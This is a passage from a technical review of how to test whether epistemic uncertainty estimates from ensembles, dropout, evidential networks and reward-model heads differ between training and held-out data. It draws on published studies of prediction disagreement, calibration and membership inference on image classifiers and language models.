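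Young considers practical ensembles, which have limited training time and tuned starting weights, to be between interpolation and complete convergence. The true epistemic uncertainty does not appear in the formula for disagreement at either extreme.

Averaging produces another kind of collapse. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, measures the disagreement between the averaged predictions of several ensembles. As the ensembles grow, their averages approach the same limit, so this disagreement approaches zero. Individual members within each ensemble still disagree, but the measure does not count that disagreement.

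If independent members have variance $v$ at some input, averages of $M$ members have variance $v/M$. Suppose the mean variance of individual members is 0.04 on the training split and 0.06 on the held-out split. For averages of 12 members, the means are about 0.0033 and 0.005. The gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0017, but the ratio is still 1.5, so passing the check does not show that the variance has fallen twelvefold.

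Kirsch showed the collapse with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, divided first into twelve pairs, then into eight triples, and so on up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their mutual-information scores on photographs of house numbers concentrated near zero and became somewhat worse at separating these photographs from CIFAR-10 images. The collapse also appeared in groups of random forests, which average many decision trees, and in a regression problem with four training points, even far from those points.

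Kirsch also found lower scores in wider networks, using ensembles of ten networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The widest networks had 128 times as many units in each hidden layer as the narrowest. From the narrowest to the widest, the mean score on digit test images fell from 0.0397 to 0.0096, while accuracy stayed between about 98% and 99%. The mean score on out-of-distribution images of clothing fell from 0.228 to 0.110. The difference between the two mean scores therefore fell from 0.19 to 0.10, but the ratio of the clothing score to the digit score rose from 5.7 to 11.5. The difference and the ratio can thus support opposite conclusions about whether a change to the model improved its uncertainty estimates.

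Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network averages over many internal parts, much like an ensemble. As evidence, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by masking different weights. Their mean score was higher than that of ten separately trained full-width networks on the digits (0.015 compared with 0.010) but lower on clothing (0.086 compared with 0.114). This supports the explanation only partly, and Kirsch leaves room for others. Kirsch also suggests, more speculatively, that infinitely wide networks converge to the same predictions regardless of their starting weights. In Young's linear model, however, extra parameters alone do not remove the disagreement. If $a^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, the fresh variance $a^2(d-n)$ approaches a positive constant as the number of weights grows.

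### Bootstrapped ensembles

In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member trains on $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the $N$ available. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, calculate that a sample misses any given example with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37%. About 37% of the members therefore did not train on a given training input, which makes the gap between epistemic uncertainty on training and unseen data smaller.

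Suppose the 63% of members that trained on an example reproduce its label exactly. The predictions of the other members have variance $v$, as they would on a fresh input, and their mean misses the label by $b$. The variance over all members is then

$$0.37\,v+0.23\,b^2,$$

where the second term comes from the distance between the two groups. Even if $b$ is zero, the training variance is 37% of the fresh variance, so the uncertainty ratio cannot exceed about 2.7. The same networks trained on the full dataset would have an infinite ratio. A ratio of 1.5 may look weak for an ordinary ensemble that fits its labels, but for a bootstrapped one it is a substantial part of the possible range.

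If $b^2$ is more than about 2.7 times $v$, the training variance exceeds the fresh variance and the check fails. Noisy labels can cause this. For example, suppose a clear photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog". The 63% of members that trained on it predict "dog" with certainty, and the others predict "cat". The mutual-information score is 0.95 bits, close to the maximum for two classes. An ordinary ensemble that fits every label would score zero, because all its members would have learned the wrong label. The bootstrapped ensemble's score is more useful, but enough such photographs would make it fail the check.

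A variant of the check separates, for each training input, the members that trained on it from those that did not, and computes the spread of each group. Both spreads are measured on the same inputs, so differences between the training and unseen data cannot affect the result. With ten members, however, the second group contains fewer than four on average, so its spread is a noisy estimate.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) uses a gentler form of resampling, in which each member trains on all the data but with a different random positive weight on each example. If the members fit every label regardless of its weight, disagreement on training inputs returns to zero and the limit of 2.7 no longer applies. Members that stop training early may not fit examples with very small weights, and then some disagreement remains.

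Jain and Bates used these weights to measure what ordinary ensembles leave out. They trained an ensemble on each of several reweighted datasets, then split the total disagreement into a part due to random seeds and a part due to the data. On test data, the ratio of the data part to the seed part was about 0.21 for CIFAR-10, 0.42 for news articles, 0.50 for ImageNet and 0.55 for photographs of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble captures only the seed part, so by this measure it misses about 17% to 35% of the total on unseen inputs. Their proof that the bootstrap estimate approaches the exact mutual information assumes a correct model with identifiable parameters, which they acknowledge is doubtful for neural networks. Even so, the experiments suggest that an ordinary ensemble's held-out mean is somewhat too small, which makes the gap too small as well.

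Standard bootstrapping also lowers accuracy. With four networks on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues reached 80.7% when all members used the full dataset and 78.4% with bootstrapping. With five networks of one design on ImageNet, the figures were 64.1% and 55.0%. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct examples without duplicates and saw a similar loss, so the missing examples were mainly responsible. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularised deep ensembles, and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse. The held-out mean in the check therefore describes models trained on about 63% of the distinct examples, and part of the gap arises because each member did not use all the available data.

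### Heads on a shared pretrained network

Training several large networks takes a lot of compute, so many practitioners train only small output networks, called heads, on top of one pretrained network, called the backbone. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such methods for reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score language models' answers. In one method, several heads receive the same features from a frozen backbone, and the spread of their scores is the uncertainty, so all disagreement comes from the heads. If the backbone gives a training input and a new input the same features, each head scores both inputs the same, and their uncertainty is therefore the same too.

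A frozen backbone also reduces the number of parameters that learn from the training split. Its own weights never change, so their number does not matter for this comparison. With a linear head on 1,000 features and 62,000 training comparisons, roughly the size of one dataset in *RewardUQ*, the least-squares formula from the previous section gives a ratio of only 1.016. The result is different when the dataset is small. For the skin-lesion photographs, Jain and Bates had 900 training images and 2,048 features from a frozen backbone. With more features than images, even a linear head can usually fit every label, and disagreement on the training images is then zero.

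*RewardUQ* also tests a single linear head with an approximate Bayesian posterior. Its uncertainty for an answer with features $z$ is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where $H$ accumulates the feature differences between the preferred and rejected answers in the training comparisons. In the study's simplified version, $H$ does not depend on which answer people preferred, so the head can pass the check even with meaningless labels, like a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters. The training data are comparisons, so the appropriate input for the check is the difference between two answers' features. A single answer's uncertainty can stay high even after many comparisons if they contain no information about the part of the score that both answers share.

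*RewardUQ* also penalizes its heads for moving away from their random starting weights, which keeps them diverse. In a linear model with Young's 60 weights and 20 examples, a very weak penalty gives a mean variance of 0 on training inputs and $40a^2$ on unseen ones. A very strong penalty keeps the weights almost at their starting values, and both means approach $60a^2$. Failing the test can therefore mean that the penalty is too strong for the heads to learn from the data.

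Fine-tuning the whole network may not solve the problem. If every member starts from the same pretrained weights, the starting scale $a$ is effectively zero. In Young's linear model, all members would then make the same prediction at every input, and the measured epistemic uncertainty would be zero on both splits. In practice, members usually differ in the order of their training examples and in a randomly initialized output layer, so their disagreement depends on these choices as well as on the data.

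Sharing only part of a network has a milder effect. Lee and colleagues trained networks that shared their first layers and then split into separate branches, so they could differ only after the split. With one or two shared layers, they were about as accurate as separate networks, or slightly more accurate. The early layers therefore need not differ for good predictions, but this result does not show whether the remaining disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty correctly.

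The backbone's own training data can also distort the check. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen backbone performed much better when the backbone had already been tuned as a reward model, in this case on about 26 million comparisons. If such a dataset includes the held-out examples, the backbone has already seen them, and the gap in uncertainty between training and held-out examples may be too small. If it includes the training split but not the held-out examples, the backbone may already separate the training examples unusually well. The heads would then agree on them partly because of the backbone's earlier training, and the gap would be too large.

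### Monte Carlo dropout

The spread in Monte Carlo dropout comes from switching units off at random, which continues however much data the network has learned from. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculate the result for a very simple network that adds up $K$ weights and drops each with probability $q$. After training on labels with mean $\bar y$, its dropout variance is

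$$\frac{Kq(1-q)\,\bar y^2}{(K(1-q)+q)^2}.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of examples or the noise in the labels. For 500 weights, a dropout probability of 0.2 and a mean label of 10, it gives a variance of 0.050. Verdoja and Kyrki trained this network on 3,200 labels and measured a variance of 0.058 when the labels had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean would be about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.031 in the second. With ten times as many labels, both posterior variances would be a tenth as large, but the dropout formula would still give 0.050.

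The variance is also proportional to the square of the value that the network predicts, so the sign of the gap can depend on which split contains larger targets. Suppose a network predicts house prices, and its dropout standard deviation is proportional to the price. Houses cost either 200,000 or 400,000 euros, and half of the training houses are expensive. If 40% of the held-out houses are expensive, the ratio of mean held-out variance to mean training variance is 0.88 and the check fails. If 60% are expensive, the ratio is 1.12 and the check passes. Neither result depends on whether the network trained on a particular house.

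Larger networks share this tendency, though not always in such a simple form. Verdoja and Kyrki trained networks with several layers on 32,000 examples of various functions and again found that the spread grew with the predicted value. The spread also depended on whether the last layer had a bias, a term added regardless of the input. When the targets varied randomly around a constant, a network with this bias stored the constant in it and set its weights to zero, so its dropout variance was zero everywhere. Without the bias, the variance was constant and depended on the dropout probability. Non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the link between the spread and the predicted value.

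Dropout may pass the test because training penalises its variance at the training inputs, but not directly at other inputs. The squared error averaged over random dropout masks is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions, so minimising it penalises both. A flexible network may therefore learn predictions that vary less across masks at the training inputs, which would produce a real gap between uncertainty on training and unseen data. The size of this gap would depend on the dropout probability and the architecture as well as on how informative the data are.

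Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for such a difference under easier conditions. They fitted models to a function of one variable, using 15, 50 or 150 training points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of the dropout network's predictions was nearly the same everywhere, and was sometimes smaller away from the data than near it. In a two-dimensional test with 10,000 training points around an empty region, the spread did not increase inside the region, although the network's errors there were large.

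These tests compare regions with and without data. The expected difference between two splits from the same source is usually smaller, so a dropout estimate that does not rise in an empty region is unlikely to show a reliable gap between the splits. Djupskås and colleagues obtained the expected shape by combining dropout networks trained from different random seeds, but the shape came from the differences between seeds, so the result is evidence for ensembles and not for dropout. If a combined estimate passes, the spread from dropout and the spread from seeds need to be checked separately.

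### Evidential networks

For two classes, an evidential network returns the two parameters of a Beta distribution, and their sum is supposed to reflect the amount of evidence. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for several common training losses this sum has a fixed target, which a setting of the loss determines. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the parameters at input $x$ become

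$$\text{prior parameters}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\times\text{true class probabilities at }x,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that pulls the output towards the prior. The number of training examples does not appear. Nor does the formula depend on whether the network trained on $x$, so two inputs with the same class probabilities have the same supposed epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 1), a clear photograph certainly shows a cat, and people call an ambiguous one a cat half the time.

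| $\lambda$ | Output for the clear photograph | Variance | Output for the ambiguous photograph | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.0059 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.0192 |
| 0.01 | Beta(101, 1) | 0.00009 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.0024 |

Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 greatly lowers the network's reported epistemic uncertainty, although the data are the same. At either setting, the ambiguous photograph has the higher variance only because its labels are noisy, and label noise is aleatoric uncertainty. Shen and colleagues also observed that the learned epistemic term stayed almost constant as the training set grew.

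If the network reaches this target, the expected gap is zero and the check correctly exposes the problem. But a network that memorises its labels can pass. For a single training example with the label "cat", the loss is lowest at Beta(101, 1) when $\lambda$ is 0.01, even if the photograph is ambiguous. A network that fits each label separately would therefore have a variance of 0.00009 on ambiguous training photographs. If it still gave Beta(51, 51) on similar unseen ones, the variance there would be about 26 times as high. This gap would come from overfitting, and a network that had learned the true class probabilities would fail the check.

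Some variants also train on out-of-distribution data, where they learn to return the prior. This can make the uncertainty high on unfamiliar sources, but it does not train the network to distinguish training examples from held-out ones of the same source. Others base the evidence on an estimate of how dense the training data are around an input. Neither addition clearly improved the detection of out-of-distribution images in the experiments of Shen and colleagues.

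They recommend training a single network to reproduce a different target, the spread of predictions among several separately trained models. The network's uncertainty can depend on the data because the models' disagreement does. The train–test check also applies to this network, but the result depends on both how much the original models disagree on each split and how accurately the network imitates that disagreement. If the network is trained only on the training inputs of an ensemble that fits every label, its training targets show almost no disagreement and don't indicate how much there should be on other inputs.

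## How large the gap should be

A positive gap is weak evidence on its own. In the linear model above, ensembles passed the check even when their uncertainty was 100 times too small or too large. Comparing the gap with a predicted size makes the check stricter. For least squares, the ratio $n/(n-p-1)$ gives a prediction, but it does not apply to networks with more parameters than examples. For classifiers, the error rates on the two splits can be used instead.

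### Disagreement and error

Two classifiers can give an input different labels only if at least one of them is wrong. If each errs on a share $e$ of the training split, they disagree on at most $2e$ of it, and on exactly $2e$ only if they never err on the same input. "Wrong" here means different from the recorded label, so the bound holds even if some recorded labels are mistaken. In a larger ensemble, the average disagreement over all pairs is at most twice the average error.

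For a bootstrapped ensemble, $e$ has to include the 37% of examples that each member never trained on. If a member errs on 6% of those and on none of the others, $e$ is about 2.2% and the bound is 4.4%.

The same bound is too loose to be useful on held-out data, where an error of 6% allows any disagreement from 0 to 12%. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a much tighter regularity. They trained pairs of image classifiers and compared their labels on test images. The share of images on which two networks disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had already seen this in networks with separate training sets. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds even when both networks train on the same images and only the random seed differs. Their averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were:

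| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

With the same training images, disagreement was about a tenth lower than the test error. Across the other experiments of this kind, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement.

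Jiang and colleagues proved that the two quantities are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated class by class. Let $h_k(x)$ be the share of training runs whose network assigns input $x$ to class $k$. The condition is that

$$P(Y=k\mid h_k(X)=q)=q$$

for every class $k$ and every share $q$. Among the photographs that 80% of runs label "cat", for instance, 80% must really show cats.

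Suppose the other 20% of runs label those photographs "dog", and the remaining photographs do show dogs. Two random runs disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2$, or 32%. A random run errs on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which gives $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8$, also 32%. The general proof takes one line. A random run errs on an input of class $k$ with probability $1-h_k$, so

$$\text{error}=\sum_k\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=k\mid h_k)\,(1-h_k)\big]=\sum_k\mathbb{E}\big[h_k(1-h_k)\big]=\text{disagreement}.$$

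The middle step uses the calibration condition. The last step holds because $h_k(1-h_k)$ is the probability that one run chooses class $k$ and a second run does not.

The equality applies to averages and can fail for a single input. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports training the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. On one test photograph, 36.2% of the trained networks chose the correct label, so the error was 63.8%. If the others all chose the same wrong label, two random networks would disagree only 46% of the time.

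Jordan's work on the variance of test error between runs also supports the equality. With two classes, if a share $\varepsilon$ of runs errs on an input, two runs disagree there with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. If errors on different inputs are independent, which Jordan found to be nearly true after long training, the variance is the average disagreement divided by $2n$, for $n$ test inputs. Calibration would make this equal to the error divided by $2n$. Jordan tested that formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the variation between them. The fit would have been poor if error and disagreement had differed greatly.

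The members of an ensemble with 0.1% training error and 6% test error should disagree on at most 0.2% of training inputs and about 6% of held-out inputs, or between 4.6% and 6% if only their seeds differ. The ratio of held-out to training disagreement should therefore be at least about 23. If measured disagreement were 0.1% on training inputs and 0.3% on held-out inputs, the gap would be positive and the ratio would be 3. But held-out disagreement would be about 15 to 20 times too small, which would mean the members were making nearly all the same mistakes.

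Such a shortfall does not always mean that the ensemble has missed epistemic uncertainty. If 5% of the held-out labels are random mistakes and every network predicts the right class, their measured error is 5% but they never disagree. The prediction works best for clean labels and for networks that fit their training data almost completely, as those of Jiang and colleagues did. If the training error is 4% and the test error is 6%, training disagreement can be at most 8%, so the error rates do not predict the sign of the gap.

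### Objections to the equality

Jiang and colleagues had presented disagreement as a way to estimate test error without labels. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) called this method circular, because confirming that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for those data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper, but maintained that calibration seems safe to assume for new data from the training source.

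Kirsch and Gal's experiments cast doubt on that assumption. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Calibration was worse still on a test set that also included images from another source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, even though the calibration meant to explain that relationship had worsened. Calibration error also sets only a loose upper limit on the difference between test error and disagreement. For the networks that differed only in their starting weights, Jiang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.098, but the actual difference was 0.030.

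Circularity is a minor problem for the train–test check because the held-out split normally has labels. The user can therefore measure both error and disagreement and see whether they are roughly equal.

The more serious objection for this purpose is that the theorem concerns total uncertainty. Kirsch and Gal show that the theorem needs only an averaged prediction and would apply equally to a single network. If one network gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat, two labels drawn at random from that prediction differ 42% of the time, even though there is no second model to disagree with. For an averaged prediction $\bar p$, the probability that two such labels differ is $1-\sum_k\bar p_k^2$. This is the total variance summed over the classes, so it contains both the epistemic and the aleatoric term.

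Comparing only the networks' top labels can exaggerate their disagreement. Suppose half the networks give "cat" a probability of 0.51 and half give it 0.49. Two networks picked at random choose different labels half the time, but the mutual-information score is only 0.0003 bits, because all the networks give nearly the same probability, close to 0.5, for this ambiguous photograph.

The error rates therefore predict label disagreement, but they only set an upper limit on the variance of the members' probabilities. If the averaged probabilities are calibrated class by class, the variance summed over classes and averaged over inputs can be anywhere from zero to the error rate of labels drawn from the averaged prediction. Someone using the mutual-information score can also compute label disagreement and compare it with the error rate. If label disagreement has the expected size but the score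 is close to zero, the members probably differ mainly on inputs where each of them is undecided.

### Evidence from membership inference

Membership inference means telling from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. Researchers call a method for doing this an attack because it can expose private records. Most attacks use the model's confidence or its loss on the example, but an attacker can also use epistemic uncertainty, guessing that the example was in the training data whenever the uncertainty is below some threshold.

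The uncertainty gap sets a minimum for how well this works. Let $F_{\text{train}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{held}}(t)$ be the shares of each split with uncertainty of at most $t$. If the uncertainty always lies between 0 and $B$, then

$$\text{gap}=\int_0^B\big(F_{\text{train}}(t)-F_{\text{held}}(t)\big)\,dt\;\le\; B\max_t\big(F_{\text{train}}(t)-F_{\text{held}}(t)\big).$$

With two classes, the mutual-information score is at most 1 bit, so a gap of 0.02 bits guarantees that some threshold catches at least 2 percentage points more of the training examples than of the held-out ones. It also follows that if no threshold does better than 2 points, the gap cannot exceed 0.02 bits.

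*Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu, 2021) studied attacks on ensembles of up to ten networks. It found that more of the ten networks are right about a typical training image than about a typical test image, and that this difference is the main reason ensembles are easier to attack than single networks. Among images that the same number of networks got right, average confidence was almost the same for training and test images.

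The number of networks that are right affects both the ensemble's average confidence and how much its networks disagree. Suppose a network that is right gives the true class a probability of 95%, and one that is wrong gives it 10%. If all ten networks in an ensemble are right, the average is 95% and the variance between networks is zero. If eight are right, the average falls to 78% and the variance rises to 0.116. So if an attack works because of the ensemble's average confidence, its success is indirect evidence of an uncertainty gap.

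For one class of CIFAR-10 images, Rezaei and colleagues measured how far the distributions of confidence on training and test images diverged, on a scale where identical distributions score zero. The divergence was 0.228 for a single network and 0.304 for an ensemble of ten. They also ran an attack that allows for the difficulty of each image. With the false-positive rate fixed at the same low level, it caught the following shares of the training images:

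| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.78% | 0.54% |
| Two networks | 2.42% | 1.52% |
| Five networks | 4.88% | 3.67% |
| Ten networks | 6.56% | 5.10% |
| Ten networks, bootstrapped | 1.72% | 4.52% |

The lower figures with bootstrapping fit the earlier calculation that bootstrapping narrows the gap. The difference in agreement was smallest early in training and widened as the networks began to overfit. On easy datasets such as handwritten digits, where the networks rarely disagreed, adding networks barely changed the attack's success.

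A successful attack shows that the model's outputs are distributed differently on the two splits. If the splits come from the same source, they differ systematically only in whether the model was trained on them, so training must have caused the difference in outputs. But that difference need not be in epistemic uncertainty. Many attacks use the true label to compute a loss, and in the regular models Watanabe analysed, the loss differs between training and new data far more than the disagreement does.

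A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the attacker may have used the wrong comparison. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a score that measures how strongly a network favours the correct label over the best alternative. An attack with one threshold for all CIFAR-100 images caught 2.88% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%, little better than guessing. The paper's own attack caught 35.75%.

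Liu and colleagues train one reference model on other data and approximate its posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, a method called the Laplace approximation. They then draw sets of weights from this posterior and score the image with each. The spread of these scores reflects the epistemic uncertainty of a model that was not trained on the image. If the sampled models' scores on a hard photograph average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network under attack scores 3, its score is four standard deviations above their mean, and it was probably trained on that photograph. On an easy photograph, the sampled models and the network might all score 6, which is no evidence of training. A single threshold between 3 and 6 would wrongly flag the easy photograph and miss the hard one.

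The released output can also hide a separation. Rezaei and colleagues proposed a defence that releases the confidence of the most confident network that agrees with the final label, instead of the ensemble's average confidence. For the same ten CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the share of training images correctly identified from 6.56% to 0.19%. The networks still disagreed as much as before, and anyone with access to all ten could compute that disagreement. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* that, for a given level of calibration, greater uncertainty of either kind also makes attacks harder because it makes a model's outputs more uniform.

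Finally, attackers have to classify individual examples, while the train–test check only compares two averages. Suppose held-out uncertainty is higher by 0.05 standard deviations and both distributions are Gaussian. A random held-out example then has higher uncertainty than a random training example only 51.4% of the time, so the attack is almost useless. With 10,000 examples in each split, however, the difference between the means is about 3.5 times its standard error. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent attacks also combine weak signals from a whole dataset.

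### Language models that see most text once

Developers usually pretrain a language model by making about one pass through a vast, general collection of text. Before the model trains on a passage, that passage is as new to it as held-out text. The passage then influences one update among a great many, and later updates can overwrite its effect, so the gap should be small.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters for one pass, on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. For each attack they also trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of web text, so any given passage was in the training data of about half of them. The attack compares the target model's loss on a passage with the losses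 of the reference models trained on it and those of the reference models that were not.

The AUC is the probability that a random training passage looks more like training data to the attack than a random unseen one does, so guessing gives 0.5. It ranged from 0.547 for the model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for the one with 85 million, with no steady trend in size. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC was 0.683, and 713 of the 1,000 passages that the attack ranked as most likely to be training data were. Training on a passage once therefore makes a detectable difference, but a small one even for an attack that uses a great deal of compute. Passages from late in training were easier to detect, so a training sample drawn only from the final batches would overstate the average gap.

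These AUCs compare losses on the same passage across models. Comparing two averages adds noise from differences between passages. An AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a shift of about 0.74 standard deviations between two Gaussian distributions. If losses vary ten times as much between passages as between models on one passage, the shift is 0.074 standard deviations of the raw loss, and a single threshold would have an AUC of 0.52.

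Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, provide a way to extrapolate to larger training sets. They trained models on random sequences, which offer no patterns to learn, and found that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. This capacity limits how much a model can memorise about an average token:

| Model and training data | Tokens per parameter | Most bits memorised per token, on average |
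|---|---|---|
| Training mix used by Hayes and colleagues | 20 | 0.18 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 0.002 |

The second row uses the sizes that Morris and colleagues give for a Llama 3 model. If memorisation causes the difference in loss between training text and new text, that difference should average at most about 0.002 bits per token for such a model.

Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula for the success of attacks that apply one loss threshold to all passages. Against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack's F1 score was 0.96 when the model was trained on 19 million short sequences and 0.55 when it was trained on 171 million. Guessing scores 0.5 in their setup. The formula predicts that the attack falls to this level from about 100 tokens per parameter, a ratio they say all contemporary language models exceed. The attack was already close to guessing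 with the larger training set, which had only about 7 tokens per parameter, but Hayes and colleagues still found a signal at 20. The prediction therefore applies to simple attacks on average passages and does not show that the trace is absent.

These studies measured loss, not epistemic uncertainty, so the expected gap in uncertainty is inferred. It should be smaller than the gap in loss, since the information that two labels share falls roughly with the square of the remaining uncertainty. As a crude analogy, counting tokens as examples in the least-squares formula gives a ratio of 1.05 at 20 tokens per parameter and 1.0005 at 1,875. For a large model after one pass, a sound estimate should produce a ratio indistinguishable from 1. A ratio of 1.5 would need another explanation, such as the two samples coming from different sources.

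Hayes and colleagues describe earlier studies of membership inference attacks that treated text published after a model's training cutoff as unseen and reported AUCs of around 0.8. Newer text differs in topic and vocabulary, which can create a gap on its own, and in controlled comparisons the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing. Repeated text can produce a real gap even when the model is nominally trained on its data only once. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorisation grows significantly with model size and with the number of copies of a passage in the training data.

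### Fine-tuning over several passes

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialised dataset, often for several passes. Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in models trained from scratch. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset. The same design trained on half the dataset had an AUC of 0.628 after one pass and 0.744 after two, so nearly all of the increase came from the second pass. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

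Capacity does not limit memorisation in fine-tuning. A model with 8 billion parameters could store about 2,900 bits for each token of a 10-million-token dataset, far more than a token contains. How much it memorises depends on the number of passes, the learning rate and how many of the weights can change. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) likewise attributes the weakness of attacks on pretraining data largely to the data being used only once, and considers fine-tuned models more exposed.

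The evidence on fine-tuned models is more mixed than this argument might suggest. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs from about 0.57 to 0.72 in one comparison, which overlaps with the results of Hayes and colleagues for a single pass. The two studies used different attacks and data, so these figures can't be used to rank the two stages of training.

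Pretraining and fine-tuning need separate checks, each with held-out text from its own source, because a language model can have almost no gap on its pretraining text and a clear one on its fine-tuning examples. Where the fine-tuned model chooses between labels, the error rates again predict how large the gap should be. Suppose several reward models, fine-tuned separately, each pick the wrong answer in 5% of the training comparisons and 25% of the held-out ones. Any two of them should disagree on at most 10% of the training comparisons and, if they are calibrated, on about 25% of the held-out ones. But people often disagree about which answer is better, and reward models that have all learned the majority's preference will agree with each other while contradicting many individual labels. For this kind of data, held-out disagreement well below 25% would not be surprising.

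## How to run the check and read the result

The train–test check needs a trained model, a sample of its training examples and a sample of held-out examples. The main difficulties are making sure the two samples differ only in whether the model was trained on them, and working out how much the gap between their epistemic uncertainty scores could vary by chance.

1. Before looking at any scores, choose the uncertainty estimate, the number of ensemble members or dropout passes, the size of gap to expect, and the smallest gap that would matter.
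2. Draw a random sample from the training split, and a held-out sample from the same source that played no part in fitting or tuning. Add out-of-distribution data as a third group if there are any.
3. Score every group with the same code, the same preprocessing and the same number of predictions per example.
4. Split the held-out sample into two random halves and compare them as if they were the two splits. The difference should be close to zero.
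5. For each group, report the mean, the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles of epistemic uncertainty, along with the mean aleatoric uncertainty and the error rate. Compute the uncertainty gap and the uncertainty ratio from the means.
6. Retrain the whole ensemble several times, and calculate a confidence interval for the gap that covers variation between examples and between training runs.
7. Compare the interval with zero, with the smallest gap that matters and with the expected size.

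### Scoring every group in the same way

Many training programs crop, flip or recolour each training image at random but leave held-out images unchanged. If these distortions stay on when the training split is scored, and each ensemble member receives a different crop, the members disagree partly because their inputs differ. This raises the training mean and can hide a real gap. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using averages over many examples, can cause a similar problem. In training mode it takes the averages from the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch. Evaluation mode prevents this, but Monte Carlo dropout needs the dropout layers to stay on while every other layer is in evaluation mode.

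In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) recommend technical tests before any test of quality, such as checking that every random-number generator has a fixed seed and that the code flags negative or near-zero estimates. Mutual information is never negative, but software computes it as the difference between two entropies. When the members almost agree, the rounding error can exceed the score and make the computed value negative. This matters most on the training split, where a small error in a tiny mean can change the ratio severalfold. Using 64-bit arithmetic largely avoids this error.

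Comparing two held-out halves is a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test in a different setting. It comes from an earlier method by Kaplan that also included positive controls, where a real effect is known to exist. A positive control for the train–test check is an ensemble trained on a small part of the data until it fits every label, which should have a clear gap. A few thousand images would make a safer control than a few hundred. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), ensembles of ten networks were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about a thousand images, average epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as expected. Below that number, it rose with more data and no longer separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

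### Which numbers to report

Most examples usually have epistemic scores near zero, while a few score much higher. Suppose 98% of held-out examples score 0.001 bits and the other 2% score 0.5 bits, while on the training split 99.5% score 0.001 bits and only 0.5% score 0.5 bits. The means are 0.0110 and 0.0035, a ratio of about 3.1, but both medians are 0.001. The 99th percentile is 0.5 bits on the held-out split and 0.001 on the training split. Together, these figures show that the gap comes from a small minority of examples, which a researcher can then inspect individually. If the medians and upper percentiles all differed by similar factors, the gap would be general across examples.

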